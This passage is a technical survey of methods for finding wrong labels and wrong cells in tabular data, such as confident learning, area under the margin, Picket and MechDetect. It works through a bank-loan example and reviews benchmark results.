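In the first row, 600 and 150 become 800 and 200. In the second, 72 and 7,128 become 90 and 8,910. The estimated number of real defaults is 800 + 90 = 890, and the bank recorded 90 of them as "repaid", a noise rate of 10%. An estimated 9,110 loans were really repaid, and the bank recorded 200 of them as "default", a noise rate of 2.2%. The scaling assumes that the 250 uncounted loans in the first row contain the same proportion of errors as the 750 counted ones. This is questionable because the uncounted loans are the ones with middling probabilities.

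There are two ways to turn the counts into a list of suspects. The default method takes the loans counted in the wrong class, here 150 + 72 = 222. The alternative uses the scaled numbers and takes the 200 loans labelled "default" and the 90 labelled "repaid" with the lowest self-confidence.

Northcutt and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the default list contains all the wrong labels and no others. Label errors may depend on a record's true class but not on its other features. In the basic version, all records of the same true class must also have the same predicted probabilities, equal to the real noise rates. Further results allow errors in the probabilities, roughly as long as no error moves a probability across its threshold.

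These conditions suit photographs better than loans, because a picture of a dog shows a dog, but a loan application doesn't show whether the borrower will repay. Suppose a table of 10,000 loans has no wrong labels, 9,000 of the loans have a default risk of 4% and 1,000 have a risk of 60%, and the model predicts these risks perfectly. There are 360 defaults in the safe group and 600 in the risky one. The thresholds are 0.39 for "default" and 0.935 for "repaid". All 360 defaults in the safe group count as errors because their probability of "repaid" is 0.96. The 400 repaid loans in the risky group also count as errors because their probability of "default" is 0.60. Confident learning thus reports 760 wrong labels where there are none, and a better model wouldn't help.

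Feature-dependent label noise causes the opposite mistake, because the model learns the false labels and the mislabelled records then pass the threshold for their assigned class.

Confident learning's output needs checking even on photographs. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) compared the errors it found in CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes, with the errors that people recognised, and the two did not match well.

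Cleanlab's *Detecting Issues in Tabular Data (Numeric/Categorical columns) with Datalab* applies the method to a similar table of student results, this time with a letter grade as the label. Using boosted trees and five-fold cross-validation, the software flagged 294 of 941 grades. One was a D for a student with scores of 89, 95 and 73, which looks wrong. The most suspicious grade was a C for a student with scores of 0.61, 0.94 and 0.78, for whom the model predicted an F. Cleanlab presents this grade as a label error, but later notes that the fractional scores are probably a mistake. If they stand for 61, 94 and 78, the average is about 78 and the C is probably correct. A low self-confidence score means that the features and the label don't match, and either may be wrong.

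### Disagreement with neighbours

One can also score a record without probabilities, by comparing its label with those of the most similar records. This requires the features, the labels, a distance measure and a number of neighbours $k$. The score is the share of the record's $k$ nearest neighbours, excluding itself, that have a different label. Wilson's 1972 version, one of the oldest in the survey by George and colleagues, flags a record if the majority vote of its neighbours contradicts its label. RegENN, the filter for numeric targets, uses the same idea.

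Much depends on how distance is measured. If one loan is for 10,000 at 1% a month and another is for 10,500 at 3%, the amounts differ by 500 and the rates by 0.02, so the rate has almost no effect on an ordinary Euclidean distance, although it is probably a better indicator of risk. Rescaling every column to the same spread fixes this but gives an irrelevant column as much weight as an important one. Categorical columns are also difficult because values such as "plumber" and "teacher" have no natural distance between them.

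Majority voting also tends to flag correct labels when the outcome is rare. In a group of loans with a 20% default risk, the probability that at least three of five neighbours repaid is 94%, so the vote would flag 94% of the genuine defaults in that group. Ranking records by the share of neighbours that disagree avoids flagging them outright, but it still places these defaults near the top.

Scores that compare a record's label with its neighbours' labels can miss an error that the neighbours share. This happens with clusters of feature-dependent errors and with duplicates, since two copies of a false record are each other's nearest neighbour.

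### Area under the margin

The area under the margin uses how the model gradually adjusts to a label during training as evidence, and doesn't need out-of-sample predictions. Pleiss, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Mislabeled Data using the Area Under the Margin Ranking*, developed it for neural networks that classify images. If someone has labelled a picture of a bird as a dog, training on that picture pushes the network to classify it as a dog, while training on all the correctly labelled birds pushes the network to classify it as a bird. The correctly labelled birds usually have the stronger effect at first, and the network learns the false label only later, by memorising that one picture.

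The inputs are the model's raw scores for each class, before their conversion into probabilities, after each of $T$ stages of training. If $z_k^{(t)}(x)$ is the raw score of class $k$ at stage $t$, then

$$\text{AUM}(x,y)=\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big(z_y^{(t)}(x)-\max_{k\ne y}z_k^{(t)}(x)\Big)$$

Suppose a mislabelled loan has margins of −2.0, −1.5, −0.8, 0.1 and 0.7 over five stages. The final model predicts the false label, so the last margin alone does not look suspicious. The average margin is −0.70, compared with 1.64 for a correctly labelled loan with margins of 0.5, 1.2, 1.8, 2.2 and 2.5.

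Boosted trees also learn in stages, one round at a time. In *Training Gradient Boosted Decision Trees on Tabular Data Containing Label Noise* (2024), Eisenbürger, Otten and colleagues investigated whether these models also learn false labels late. They mislabelled some records in a table of forest types and trained for 100 rounds. At first, the model mostly predicted the true class of these records. Predictions of the false label became as common after about 60 rounds when the errors always replaced a given class with the same other class, and after about 95 rounds when the errors were spread evenly over the classes. For their detector, Eisenbürger and colleagues average the margins over five rounds and treat a negative average as a sign of a wrong label.

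The most common mistake is to flag a correct record that the model learns slowly. A loan for a fishing boat, for example, may have a low average margin because the data contains few similar loans. Zero is not a universal cut-off either. After corrupting 40% of the labels in CIFAR-100, an image dataset with 100 classes, Pleiss and colleagues found that up to 40% of the *correctly* labelled pictures had a negative average margin. Mislabelled records can also have a high average margin if their errors follow a pattern, because the model can learn the pattern in the first few rounds, before it has learned to predict the correct labels.

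### Self-influence

Another approach measures how much the model's prediction for a record depends on that record's own label. If the model predicts default for loan C only because loan C is in the training data, no other loan supports that label. The direct test is to remove the record, refit the model and see how far the prediction moves. Doing this for every record in a large table takes a lot of computation, so statisticians approximate the result with *influence functions*.

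The inputs are a fitted model, the gradient $g$ of the record's loss (a vector showing how the loss changes with each model parameter) and the matrix $H$ of second derivatives of the total loss. Removing the record raises its own loss by approximately

$$g^{\top}H^{-1}g$$

and this number is its self-influence. For a logistic regression with two classes, it works out as

$$\big(1-\hat p_y(x)\big)^2\;x^{\top}H^{-1}x$$

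where $\hat p_y(x)$ now comes from the model that has seen the record. The first factor is the squared residual. The second grows as the features become more unusual. In least-squares regression, the corresponding factor is the *leverage*, which measures how strongly a record's own value pulls the fitted model's prediction for that record.

Self-influence is therefore high for unusual records, even if they are correct. Suppose an ordinary car loan and a boat loan both have a residual of 0.9, and the second factor is 0.002 for the car loan and 0.05 for the boat loan. Their self-influence is 0.0016 and 0.0405, so the boat loan ranks far higher. The rescaled score $S_a$ for numeric targets would instead lower the boat loan's rank because its prediction is so uncertain. Self-influence is more useful for finding records with a large effect on the model than for estimating which labels are false.

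Duplicated errors are even harder to detect with this method. If a faulty import has written the same false record ten times, removing one copy barely changes the model's prediction because the other nine remain, so all ten have low self-influence.

Trees have no smooth parameters, so one can't calculate $g$ and $H$ for them. A substitute that works for any model is to fit it to many bootstrap samples and compare the predictions of the models trained with a record to those of the models trained without it. Each sample leaves out about 37% of the records, so both groups are large. If the average predicted default probability for loan C is 0.55 with the loan and 0.04 without it, the difference of 0.51 comes from its own label.

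### Gradient agreement

During training, each record pushes the model's parameters in some direction, given by its gradient. AGRA (adaptive gradient-based outlier removal) tests whether that direction agrees with the direction of other records. Sedova, Zellinger and Roth (2023), in *Learning with Noisy Labels by Adaptive Gradient-Based Outlier Removal*, designed it as a way of training a model, and five of their seven test datasets consist of text. At each training step, it does the following:

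1. Draw a batch of records for the next update and a separate comparison batch of the same size from the same table.
2. Calculate the gradient $g_i$ of each record in the update batch and the combined gradient $G$ of the comparison batch.
3. Calculate the cosine similarity $\dfrac{g_i\cdot G}{\lVert g_i\rVert\,\lVert G\rVert}$, which is 1 for the same direction and −1 for opposite directions.
4. Leave out every record whose similarity is zero or negative, then update the model with the rest.

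AGRA decides again at each step whether to leave a record out, so a record left out at one step can return later. An optional version can also switch a record to an alternative label if that label gives a higher, positive similarity.

Sedova and colleagues stress that a record can fail this test without being mislabelled. A mislabelled record can also pass it. Their example is a review that says a film was by no means great but is wrongly labelled "positive". Early in training, a model can still learn from it that "great" is a positive word, and the review becomes harmful only later. Judging a record by whether it helps at a given stage makes sense for training, but finding wrong labels is a different task. George and colleagues use the similarity as a trust score for that task.

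In a logistic regression with two classes, the gradient is the feature vector multiplied by the signed residual. Dividing the gradient by its length cancels the size of the residual. For a given comparison batch, the similarity therefore depends only on the record's features and label, and switching the label reverses only its sign. Among loans with identical features and a 50% default risk, AGRA would at any one step keep all the defaults and drop all the repaid loans, or do the opposite. The effect softens over many steps because the comparison batch changes, but an individual decision about such a loan is little evidence of whether its label is correct.

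Rare classes are the other weak point. If 4% of the loans are defaults, a random comparison batch of 50 contains two on average, and its combined gradient mostly reflects repaid loans. Correctly labelled defaults then look like outliers, so Sedova and colleagues draw records with a probability inversely proportional to the size of their class. The method also relies on most labels in the comparison batch being correct. *Learning from Noisy Labels via Self-Taught On-the-Fly Meta Loss Rescaling* (2024) proposes a competing method and lists the need for comparison batches, class balancing and extra gradient calculations among the differences between the two.

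### From neural networks to trees and linear models

Methods that follow the training of a neural network need a series of increasingly complex models. George and colleagues obtain one from boosted trees by treating the first tree as one model, the first two trees as the next, and so on. Training a linear model by gradient descent gives a new version after each pass through the table. A single decision tree also gives a series as it grows from its first split to its full size. The formula for the area under the margin applies unchanged to any of these series.

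Gradient-based scores are harder to adapt to trees and linear models. One detector for neural networks measures how much a class's raw score changes when the input features change slightly, then calculates the variance of this gradient during training. A tree's prediction is flat except for sudden jumps, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. George and colleagues instead shift each feature by a small finite amount and record the change in the prediction. In a linear model, the gradient of the raw score is the same for every record, so it can't be used to rank them. For these models, they used the gradient of the predicted probability, which varies between records. The adapted methods gave mixed results.

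For boosted trees, Eisenbürger and colleagues use the derivative of a record's loss with respect to its raw scores, a gradient that the software already calculates. On the forest data, this gradient was on average 1.5 times as large for mislabelled records as for correct ones by the tenth round. With the usual loss for classification, its largest component is $1-\hat p_y(x)$, so the method uses the same residual as before, but measured during training instead of out of sample.

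### A density test from medical imaging

Chaudhry, Rotenberg and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Label Error Detection*, model how the features are distributed within each class instead of predicting the label from the features. They developed the method, ALED, for medical images with two possible labels, such as healthy and diseased.

ALED first trains a neural network on the images and takes the values from just before its final classification layer as features. It reduces these to a few dimensions, using the direction between the two class averages and some random directions. It then fits a multivariate normal distribution to each class with an estimator that resists outliers, so that a minority of wrong labels has little effect on the fit. After repeating this with different random directions and averaging the densities, it calculates

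$$\Lambda=\frac{f_{\text{other}}(x)}{f_{\text{recorded}}(x)}$$

where $f$ is the density of the record's features under each class. If $\Lambda$ exceeds a threshold, ALED flags the label. Chaudhry and colleagues report that it found more of the errors in their medical images than confident learning did, without losing precision.

The density test needs only a list of numbers for each record, so one could apply it to the numeric columns of a table or to features from a network trained on the table. But the argument for normal distributions comes from the theory of wide neural networks and doesn't apply to raw columns. Loan amounts are skewed, terms cluster at 12, 24 and 36 months, and occupations aren't numbers.

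The ratio also does not account for how common each class is. Suppose a loan is labelled "repaid", but the density of its features is five times as high among defaults as among repaid loans. If 96% of all loans are repaid, "repaid" is still 4.8 times as probable as "default", yet a threshold of 1 would flag the label. A bank would have to adjust the threshold for this and test the method on its own kind of data before relying on it.

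## Checks on every column and on the whole record

The scores for numeric targets and class labels test one column on the assumption that the others are correct. In Cleanlab's table of student grades, a C therefore ranked as the most suspicious label, although the mistake was probably in the exam scores. Any column can contain the error, so a check of the whole record has to test each column in turn.

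### Fixed rules

The simplest rules limit a single column. A range rule might require the monthly payment to be positive and smaller than the amount lent. An arithmetic identity, such as the payment formula, ties several columns together. A *functional dependency* also ties columns together, but without a formula. It requires records that agree in certain columns to agree in another. For example, two loans with the same amount, rate and term must have the same payment.

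| Loan | Range rule | Functional dependency | Payment formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, correct | passes | conflicts with B | passes |
| B, wrong payment | passes | conflicts with A and C | fails |
| C, wrong label | passes | conflicts with B | passes |
| D, no such loan | passes | passes | passes |

The dependency shows that at least one of loans A, B and C is wrong, but not which. It is probably loan B, because A and C agree. If a faulty import had given all three loans the same wrong payment, they would satisfy the dependency and only the formula would catch the error. Loan D has no partner with the same terms, so the dependency doesn't test it.

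When a record breaks a rule, some value is wrong or the rule doesn't apply to that record, as with the discount for bank staff.

Rules also need a tolerance. If the bank stores rates rounded to a tenth of a percentage point, a true rate of 1.05% may appear as 1.0%, and the correct payment will differ from the formula's result by 2.81. A check that allows this difference also misses typing errors of the same size.

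Validation software for machine learning mostly checks data types, value ranges and statistics of single columns. Liu, Zhou and Rekatsinas (2020) object in *Picket* that such checks ignore how the columns relate to one another. Hand-written rules can capture only relations that are known and exact. For example, larger loans tend to go to people with higher incomes. A rule enforcing this tendency would reject many correct records, but a model can learn it.

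### One model per column

ALSO, short for attribute-wise learning for scoring outliers, fits one regression model per column, with all other columns as inputs. It first rescales every column to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and it uses cross-validation, so each prediction is out-of-sample. If $x_k$ is the value in column $k$ and $\hat x_k$ its prediction, the record's score is

$$\text{ALSO}(x)=\sqrt{\frac{\sum_k w_k\,(x_k-\hat x_k)^2}{\sum_k w_k}}\qquad\qquad w_k=1-\min(1,R_k)$$

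$R_k$ is the typical size of the model's errors in column $k$ relative to the errors from always guessing the column's average. A model no better than guessing has an $R_k$ of 1 or more, and its column gets a weight of zero. An $R^2$ of 0.50 corresponds to an $R_k$ of 0.71 and a weight of 0.29. A column gets a weight of 0.90 when its $R^2$ is 0.99.

The weights matter because residuals in unpredictable columns are pure noise. Suppose a table has 50 unpredictable columns, such as customer numbers, and one payment column with an $R_k$ of 0.10. A payment that is 3 standard deviations from its prediction adds 9 to the unweighted sum of squared residuals. The unpredictable columns add about 50 for every record, with a standard deviation of 10 between records if their values are normally distributed, so the wrong payment is hard to detect. With ALSO's weights, the payment adds 8.1 to the sum in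 the numerator and the unpredictable columns add nothing.

*Detecting Unusual Input-Output Associations in Multivariate Conditional Data* (2016) describes a related method that predicts output columns from input columns. It reports that weighting each output by the reliability of its model greatly improved detection of simulated outliers and made the results more stable. Letting the weights vary between regions of the table added little.

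The scaling is easy to get wrong. An R implementation, *Attribute-wise Learning for Scoring Outliers (ALSO) with Random Forest*, calculates the weight as 1 minus the root mean squared error, with a minimum of zero. This equals $w_k$ only if the columns are already standardised, which the code apparently leaves to the user. Without that step, a loan amount in euros would have an error far above 1, so its weight would be zero and it would drop out of the score.

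FRaC, short for feature regression and classification, also fits a model to every column but measures surprise in place of squared distance:

$$\text{FRaC}(x)=\sum_k\Big(-\log p_k(x_k\mid x_{-k})-H_k\Big)$$

Here $x_{-k}$ stands for the record's other columns, and $p_k$ is the probability of the recorded value given the model's prediction and its usual errors. For a numeric column, $p_k$ is a probability density. $H_k$ is the column's entropy, the average surprise for someone who knows only how common each value is. Missing cells contribute zero.

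Subtracting the entropy from the surprise puts numbers and categories on one scale. If 4% of all loans default and the model also gives loan C a 4% chance of default, its default label contributes 3.22 − 0.17 = 3.05. A "no default" label on a loan with the same predicted chance contributes −0.13. The customer's month of birth, which nothing else in the table predicts, has a surprise of about 2.48 for every month and an entropy of 2.48, so it contributes about zero for every record.

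Unpredictable numeric columns do more harm because they add noise. If their values are normally distributed, each contributes zero on average with a standard deviation of 0.71, so 50 of them add noise with a standard deviation of about 5. FRaC still finds the wrong payment easily, because the payment is off by 3 of the column's standard deviations, which is 30 times the model's usual error and adds about 450 to the score. However, a column with a nearly perfect model can dominate the score, so a harmless rounding difference there may outrank a serious error elsewhere.

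Both methods fail when the same mistake appears in two columns. Suppose the table holds the loan amount in euros and in dollars, and the software calculates the dollars from the euros. If someone mistypes the euro amount, each column still predicts the other perfectly. Because one column is calculated from the other, ALSO gives both nearly full weight, and their tiny residuals hide the mismatch between the loan amount and the rest of the record.

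### Which cell is wrong?

One wrong cell affects several residuals, because it is the recorded value in one model and an input to the others. For loan B, the payment formula gives each column from the other three. The last column of the table below assumes standard deviations of 5,000 for the amount, 0.3 percentage points for the rate, 12 for the number of months and 500 for the payment.

| Column | Recorded | Implied by the other three | Gap in standard deviations |
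|---|---|---|---|
| Amount | 10,000 | 8,874.52 | 0.2 |
| Monthly rate | 1% | −0.84% | 6.1 |
| Months | 12 | 13.6 | 0.1 |
| Payment | 788.49 | 888.49 | 0.2 |

The payment is wrong, but the rate has by far the largest gap. A model trained on real loans would be unlikely to predict a negative rate, but even a prediction of 0.5% would leave a gap of 1.7 standard deviations, which is still the largest. A reviewer who sorts a record's columns by residual may therefore check the wrong cell first.

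It helps to ask which single change would make the record consistent. *Anomaly Attribution with Likelihood Compensation* (2022) does something similar for an unusual prediction error by scoring each feature by the shift that would bring the prediction and the record closer together. A positive score means a higher value would fit better. Two popular ways of explaining predictions did worse in its tests on house prices. LIME, which approximates the model with a simple one around the record, gives the same explanation whatever the recorded price is, so it can't explain why this price looks wrong. Shapley values, which divide a prediction among the features, were sensitive to noise. In repeated resampling, the scores of the three leading features varied by 35.3% relative to their average.

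A prediction error may also come from the recorded target, so *Causal-discovery-based root-cause analysis and its application in time-series prediction error diagnosis* (2024) divides the unusualness of the error among all the features and the target.

For loan B, no such method can determine from the four columns alone whether the payment or the amount is wrong. A fifth column with the total repayment of 10,661.88 would settle which one is wrong. That total is twelve times 888.49, so the payment of 788.49 would break two rules, and changing the amount could not fix both.

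### Rare records and contradictory records

General-purpose outlier detectors flag records that are far from the others. A distance-based detector might score each record by its average distance to its nearest neighbours. An *isolation forest* instead builds many trees, each of which repeatedly splits the records at a random value in a random column until every record is alone. A record that is alone after only a few splits counts as an outlier.

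In lecture slides on anomaly detection, Paulheim (2024) works through an example with two columns, both running from 0 to 1. One point lies at (0, 0), and the nearest values above zero are 0.52 in the first column and 0.62 in the second. A random cut has a probability of 0.5 × 0.52 + 0.5 × 0.62 = 0.57 of falling into one of these gaps and isolating the point. For a point at the edge of the main group, the probability of isolation by one cut is 0.045. Points inside the group need at least two cuts.

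Two more loans show how this differs from a test for contradictions:

| Loan | Amount | Monthly rate | Months | Monthly payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E, correct | 900,000 | 0.4% | 240 | 5,840.62 |
| F, wrong payment | 10,000 | 1% | 12 | 1,776.98 |

A loan as large as E is rare in a table of small consumer loans, so an isolation forest would separate it after very few cuts, even though its payment is correct. Loan F's payment is twice what it should be, but no single cut isolates the loan because each of its values also occurs in other loans. A model that has learned how the columns relate gives loan F a large residual. It gives loan E a small residual only if it extrapolates well from small loans to large ones, which decision trees generally don't do.

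A distance-based detector might find loan F, because loan A is identical except for a payment 1.8 standard deviations lower. But in a table with 40 unrelated columns, two correct loans are typically about nine standard deviations apart, so a gap of 1.8 in one column hardly matters.

Some problems in data can also be visible only across several records. *Model-based Exception Mining for Object-Relational Data* (2018) gives an example with two features, which can be pictured as facts about a footballer's matches. The features are unrelated for normal players but strongly associated for outliers, and both groups have nearly the same range of values in each column. A single match by an outlying player therefore looks normal, and the association appears only when many of that player's matches are examined together. Loans from a dishonest broker could show the same kind of pattern.

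Detectors of rare values work better when they compare records of the same type. Paulheim describes a search for errors in DBpedia, a database that software extracts from Wikipedia. DBpedia listed the Australian village of Semaphore with 28,322,006 inhabitants, more than the 23,379,555 it gave for the whole country. Such a number would be ordinary for a country, so the error is easier to detect when villages are compared only with other villages. The search split the data by type and found errors with a precision of about 90%. Paulheim adds that an adult 58 cm tall or a vehicle 7.4 m high is still hard for a machine to judge, because either could be an error or a real extreme.

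### Picket

Picket, the system from Liu and colleagues, replaces the separate column models with a single neural network that handles numbers, categories and short texts. The network hides one cell of a record and predicts it from the others, then does the same for each remaining column. For numbers, the loss is the squared residual. For categories and texts, the network has to pick out the recorded value from a set that also contains four random alternatives, and the loss is $-\log$ of the probability it gives to that value. Picket needs no verified records for training, but assumes that fewer than half of the records are corrupted. It filters them during training:

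1. Train on the whole table for 50 passes.
2. Train for 20 more passes and record the average loss $\ell_k(x)$ of every cell.
3. Divide each loss by the median loss $m_k$ of its column, and add up the results to get $L(x)=\sum_k \ell_k(x)/m_k$.
4. Remove every record whose $L(x)$ is above an upper threshold or below a lower one.
5. Continue training on the rest.

The network typically needs 100 to 500 passes before it stops improving, so the filter uses losses from early on, when the network has memorised few individual errors. In Liu and colleagues' comparison, these early losses consistently separated clean and corrupted records better than the losses after training. The median puts every column on the same scale but, unlike ALSO's weights, doesn't suppress an unpredictable column, which still adds noise.

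Step 4 removes records with an unusually low loss. Liu and colleagues reason that random and systematic errors make a record inconsistent, which raises its loss, whereas effective poisoned records tend to cluster in a few places and look normal. A network learns such a cluster quickly, so the loss on those records drops below the loss on clean ones. They found this pattern on one of their datasets. But exact duplicates and very common correct records are also easy to learn. If a bank sells thousands of identical standard loans, the lower threshold could remove some of those records. Liu and colleagues set the thresholds on a relatively clean sample if there is one, and otherwise cut off abnormal peaks and thin tails in the histogram of losses.

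For the main tests, Liu and colleagues corrupted 20% of the records. Random errors affected 30% of the cells in those records. They added noise with a standard deviation of 3 to standardised numbers and swapped categories at random. Systematic errors added 3 to the standardised numbers or replaced categories by a fixed scheme. For the adversarial test, an algorithm constructed poisoned records to damage a particular model. The table shows AUROC on data that the detectors had not trained on. The autoencoder is another neural network that reconstructs records.

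| Dataset and corruption | Isolation forest | Robust autoencoder | Picket |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wine, random | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| Wine, systematic | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.97 |
| Wine, poison against a neural network | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Census incomes, random | 0.78 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Census incomes, systematic | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.92 |
| Restaurants, random | 0.48 | 0.70 | 0.93 |
| Restaurants, systematic | 0.48 | 0.66 | 0.88 |
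| Food, real errors | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.55 |

Picket had its largest lead on the restaurant data, which are mostly text. In simulated tables with ten numeric columns, it did better when the columns were more closely related, while the strength of the relationship made no difference to the other detectors. This is good evidence that Picket uses contradictions between columns.

The score of 0.99 on poisoned records is less impressive than it looks, because the isolation forest did equally well. These records must have been easy to isolate, so the test provides little evidence about detecting poison that blends in with the table. On a second dataset, of pulsar candidates, the isolation forest did poorly and Picket did better.

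Filtering repaired most of the damage from this poison. A logistic regression for wine quality was 75.5% accurate when trained on clean data, 68.5% when trained on poisoned data, and 75.0% when Picket first filtered the poisoned data with thresholds from the histogram. Across both datasets and three types of model, the filter recovered between 85% and 100% of the lost accuracy. Random and systematic errors reduced accuracy much less, and filtering sometimes made the model slightly worse.

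The food data are the only data in the table with real errors, which people had marked by hand in 30.3% of 3,000 records. Every detector performed close to chance on them. Liu and colleagues say this is because the errors are small and barely affect the models trained on the data. They may be right, but the high figures in the table come from corruption the researchers designed themselves. An error of 3 standard deviations in nearly a third of a record's cells is much easier to spot than one mistyped digit.

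Picket also tends to remove rare records. Liu and colleagues had each detector remove 20% of the table and measured how many correct records from minority groups remained. With random errors in the census data, the isolation forest kept correct records of racial minorities 45 percentage points less often than those of the majority, and Picket kept them 5 points less often. For speakers of minority languages in a household survey, the gap was 56 points with the isolation forest and 37 with Picket.

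The method is also slow. Training on 32,561 census records took about 2.3 hours on a data-centre GPU, and training time grows roughly with the square of the number of columns.

### Language models as checkers

A language model can check a row of a table in two ways. One can write the row out as text, with column names, and ask whether anything looks wrong, or use the probability the model gives to each value as a measure of surprise, as in FRaC. Either way, the model can draw on knowledge that isn't in the table, such as the fact that no village has 28 million inhabitants. For an exact relation such as the payment formula, a few lines of code take less compute and are more reliable. A language model can't detect the wrong default label on Loan C either, because general knowledge about borrowers doesn't include whether this one defaulted. Tests on well-known public tables may overstate how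 well a model finds errors, since it may have seen the correct versions in training.

### Do the errors depend on the data?

Once a bank has found some errors, it can ask whether they follow a pattern. Jung, Chandler and colleagues (2025), in *MechDetect*, turn this into a prediction problem. Their method needs correct data and an *error mask*, which marks each cell as right or wrong. To examine one column, it trains a classifier to predict that column's mask in three different set-ups:

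- **Complete:** the classifier sees all columns.
- **Shuffled:** it sees all columns, but the mask is in random order, which destroys any real pattern.
- **Excluded:** it sees all columns except the one under examination.

Ten-fold cross-validation gives ten AUROC values for each set-up, and a rank test compares the set-ups. If "complete" does no better than "shuffled", MechDetect treats the errors as independent of the data. If it beats "shuffled" but not "excluded", the errors depend on other columns. If it beats both, they depend on the column's own correct values.

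The bank's default column misses every default after the first twelve months. A classifier can predict these errors well from the loan terms and the true outcomes, but from the terms alone it can only identify long loans as at risk of being mislabelled. "Complete" therefore wins both comparisons, which shows the bank that the errors depend on the outcome itself.

Jung and colleagues tested MechDetect on 101 datasets after deleting 10% to 90% of the values in a column. It identified the type of pattern correctly in 89.14% of cases. With half the values missing, the median accuracy across datasets was about 95% for independent errors, 100% for errors that depend on other columns and 86% for those that depend on the column itself. The last type is the hardest to identify because other columns often contain much the same information, so excluding the column makes little difference.

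Missing values are convenient for testing MechDetect because they are easy to locate. Wrong values have to be found first, and a residual check flags more records where the table is sparse or outcomes are hard to predict. Its mask therefore depends on the data even if the errors don't, and MechDetect would report that dependence as a pattern in the errors. MechDetect also needs the correct values. When Jung and colleagues trained on the damaged tables, the method almost never recognised independent errors, because the classifier could locate the errors from the gaps. They point out that this shortcut is specific to missing values, but they did not test other kinds of error. A bank would do better to check a random sample of loans against the original contracts and payments, which gives it both the correct values and a mask that no detector has influenced.

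## Measured comparisons of the detection methods

Most of the results so far come from researchers who were introducing a detector and chose which others to compare it with. A benchmark instead runs several existing detectors on the same data. In *AQuA*, Goswami, Sanil and colleagues (2023) reviewed earlier studies of label errors and found that most had used images, fewer than 15 had used text and only 7 had used tables. Jackson, Groth and Harmouch, who built a benchmark of 15 datasets with several kinds of label noise, say that existing research mainly examines random noise.

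Experts who check only the flagged records can measure a detector's precision but not its recall, because they never see the errors it missed. Most benchmarks therefore take a table with trusted labels and change some of them. Any errors that were already in the table count as correct labels. The rule for choosing which labels to change can also determine what the benchmark measures.

### Errors on the wrong side of the boundary

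The newest comparison, by Ali, Kang and Seneviratne (2026), in *Adaptive Ensemble Selection for Noisy Labels on Tabular Data*, uses only tables. Four are standard test tables, two hold gene activity in cells and two hold genetic variants, and none has more than 1,500 records after sampling. Ali and colleagues changed between 5% and 50% of the labels and ran eight detectors:

- Three use the out-of-sample probability of the recorded label, from a logistic regression, a random forest or boosted trees.
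- One ranks records by a margin from a cross-validated logistic regression, using Cleanlab's software. Ali and colleagues call it confident learning, although it leaves out the step that counts records against class thresholds.
- Two compare a record's label with those of similar records.
- Two are general outlier detectors, which look only at the features.

They also trained a small neural network to combine the detectors. It weights each detector based on 19 properties of the table, such as the number of classes and the skewness of the features.

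The combination did about as well as confident learning alone by both AUROC and F1 ($2PR/(P+R)$ for precision $P$ and recall $R$). On one of the genetic tables, the combination's F1 was more than 0.05 higher when 40% or 50% of the labels were wrong. On the chess table, confident learning did better at every error rate. The outlier detectors were nearly useless on most tables, which makes sense because changing a label doesn't make the features unusual.

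Ali and colleagues wanted to imitate annotators, who make most of their mistakes on ambiguous cases. They fitted a logistic regression to the original labels and changed the labels with the lowest self-confidence. This selected the records whose original labels were least probable under the model, not the ambiguous ones. For example, a loan that really defaulted although the model gave it a 4% chance of default would be among the first to change. Its new label, "no default", has a probability of 96%, so the false record looks more ordinary than the true one did.

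If the logistic regression misclassifies 15% of the records in a two-class table, every label changed at an error rate of 5% or 10% ends up matching the model's prediction, so the experiment tests detectors on errors that agree with the rest of the table. Ali and colleagues found that detection generally improved as the error rate rose, and they attribute this to there being more errors to find. A more likely explanation is that only the higher rates reach records that the model had classified correctly, where a changed label conflicts with the prediction.

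They also report that how well each detector works depends on the table's properties. For example, neighbour votes did relatively well when classes were unbalanced. This is plausible, but eight tables are very few for a study of 19 properties.

### Twenty detectors on tables

In *Benchmarking machine learning methods for the identification of mislabeled data*, Nazaretyan, Leser and Kircher (2025) tested 20 methods on tables with artificial errors and on a genomic table with known real errors. They varied the amount and type of noise and the sample size. No method was best throughout, and Ali and colleagues later took the idea of combining detectors partly from this finding. Methods that combine several models did, however, often outperform single models.

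The methods had lower precision than recall. Average recall ranged from 0.48 to 0.77 across methods, and average precision from 0.16 to 0.55. Most methods did best when 20% to 30% of the labels were wrong. At those rates, the best methods found about 80% of the errors with a precision between 0.58 and 0.65.

A detector's precision would be lower in a table with fewer wrong labels, even if it flagged the same shares of wrong and correct labels. Suppose 2,500 of 10,000 loans have wrong labels and a detector finds 80% of them with a precision of 60%. It flags 2,000 wrong labels and 1,333 correct ones, or 18% of all the correct labels. If only 200 labels were wrong, the same rates would lead it to flag 160 wrong labels and about 1,740 correct ones, a precision of 8%.

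### Scores from training and scores from cross-validation

Pickler, Kamassury and Silva (2025), in *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods*, avoid choosing a cut-off by giving every detector the number of wrong labels. On seven tables, they gave 20% of the records a random wrong label, trained a small neural network, and had each detector flag exactly 20% of the records. They report the share of wrong labels each detector missed, which would be 80% if records were flagged at random. Because each detector flagged as many records as there were wrong labels, the share it caught is both its recall and its precision.

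The table shows these percentages for some of the methods:

| Dataset | Loss at the end of training | Average margin | Average margin, cross-validated | Margin of average probabilities | CTRL | Confident learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cardiotocography | 45.4 | 31.1 | 33.1 | 30.6 | 20.9 | 41.0 |
| Credit card fraud | 13.6 | 11.5 | 25.3 | 11.5 | 12.1 | 36.7 |
| Human activity | 33.9 | 7.7 | 14.5 | 8.3 | 7.4 | 26.5 |
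| Letters | 9.1 | 3.2 | 7.0 | 3.7 | 3.3 | 20.5 |
| Mushrooms | 2.7 | 0.2 | 1.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 4.7 |
| Satellite | 10.5 | 10.7 | 10.2 | 10.7 | 9.5 | 17.1 |
| Sensorless drive | 0.7 | 0.6 | 4.7 | 0.6 | 1.3 | 17.9 |

The average margin is the area under the margin from Pleiss and colleagues. The method two places after it averages the class probabilities over all passes through the data before taking the margin. CTRL groups records by how their scores change during training, then uses a vote across the groups to identify records that look wrong.

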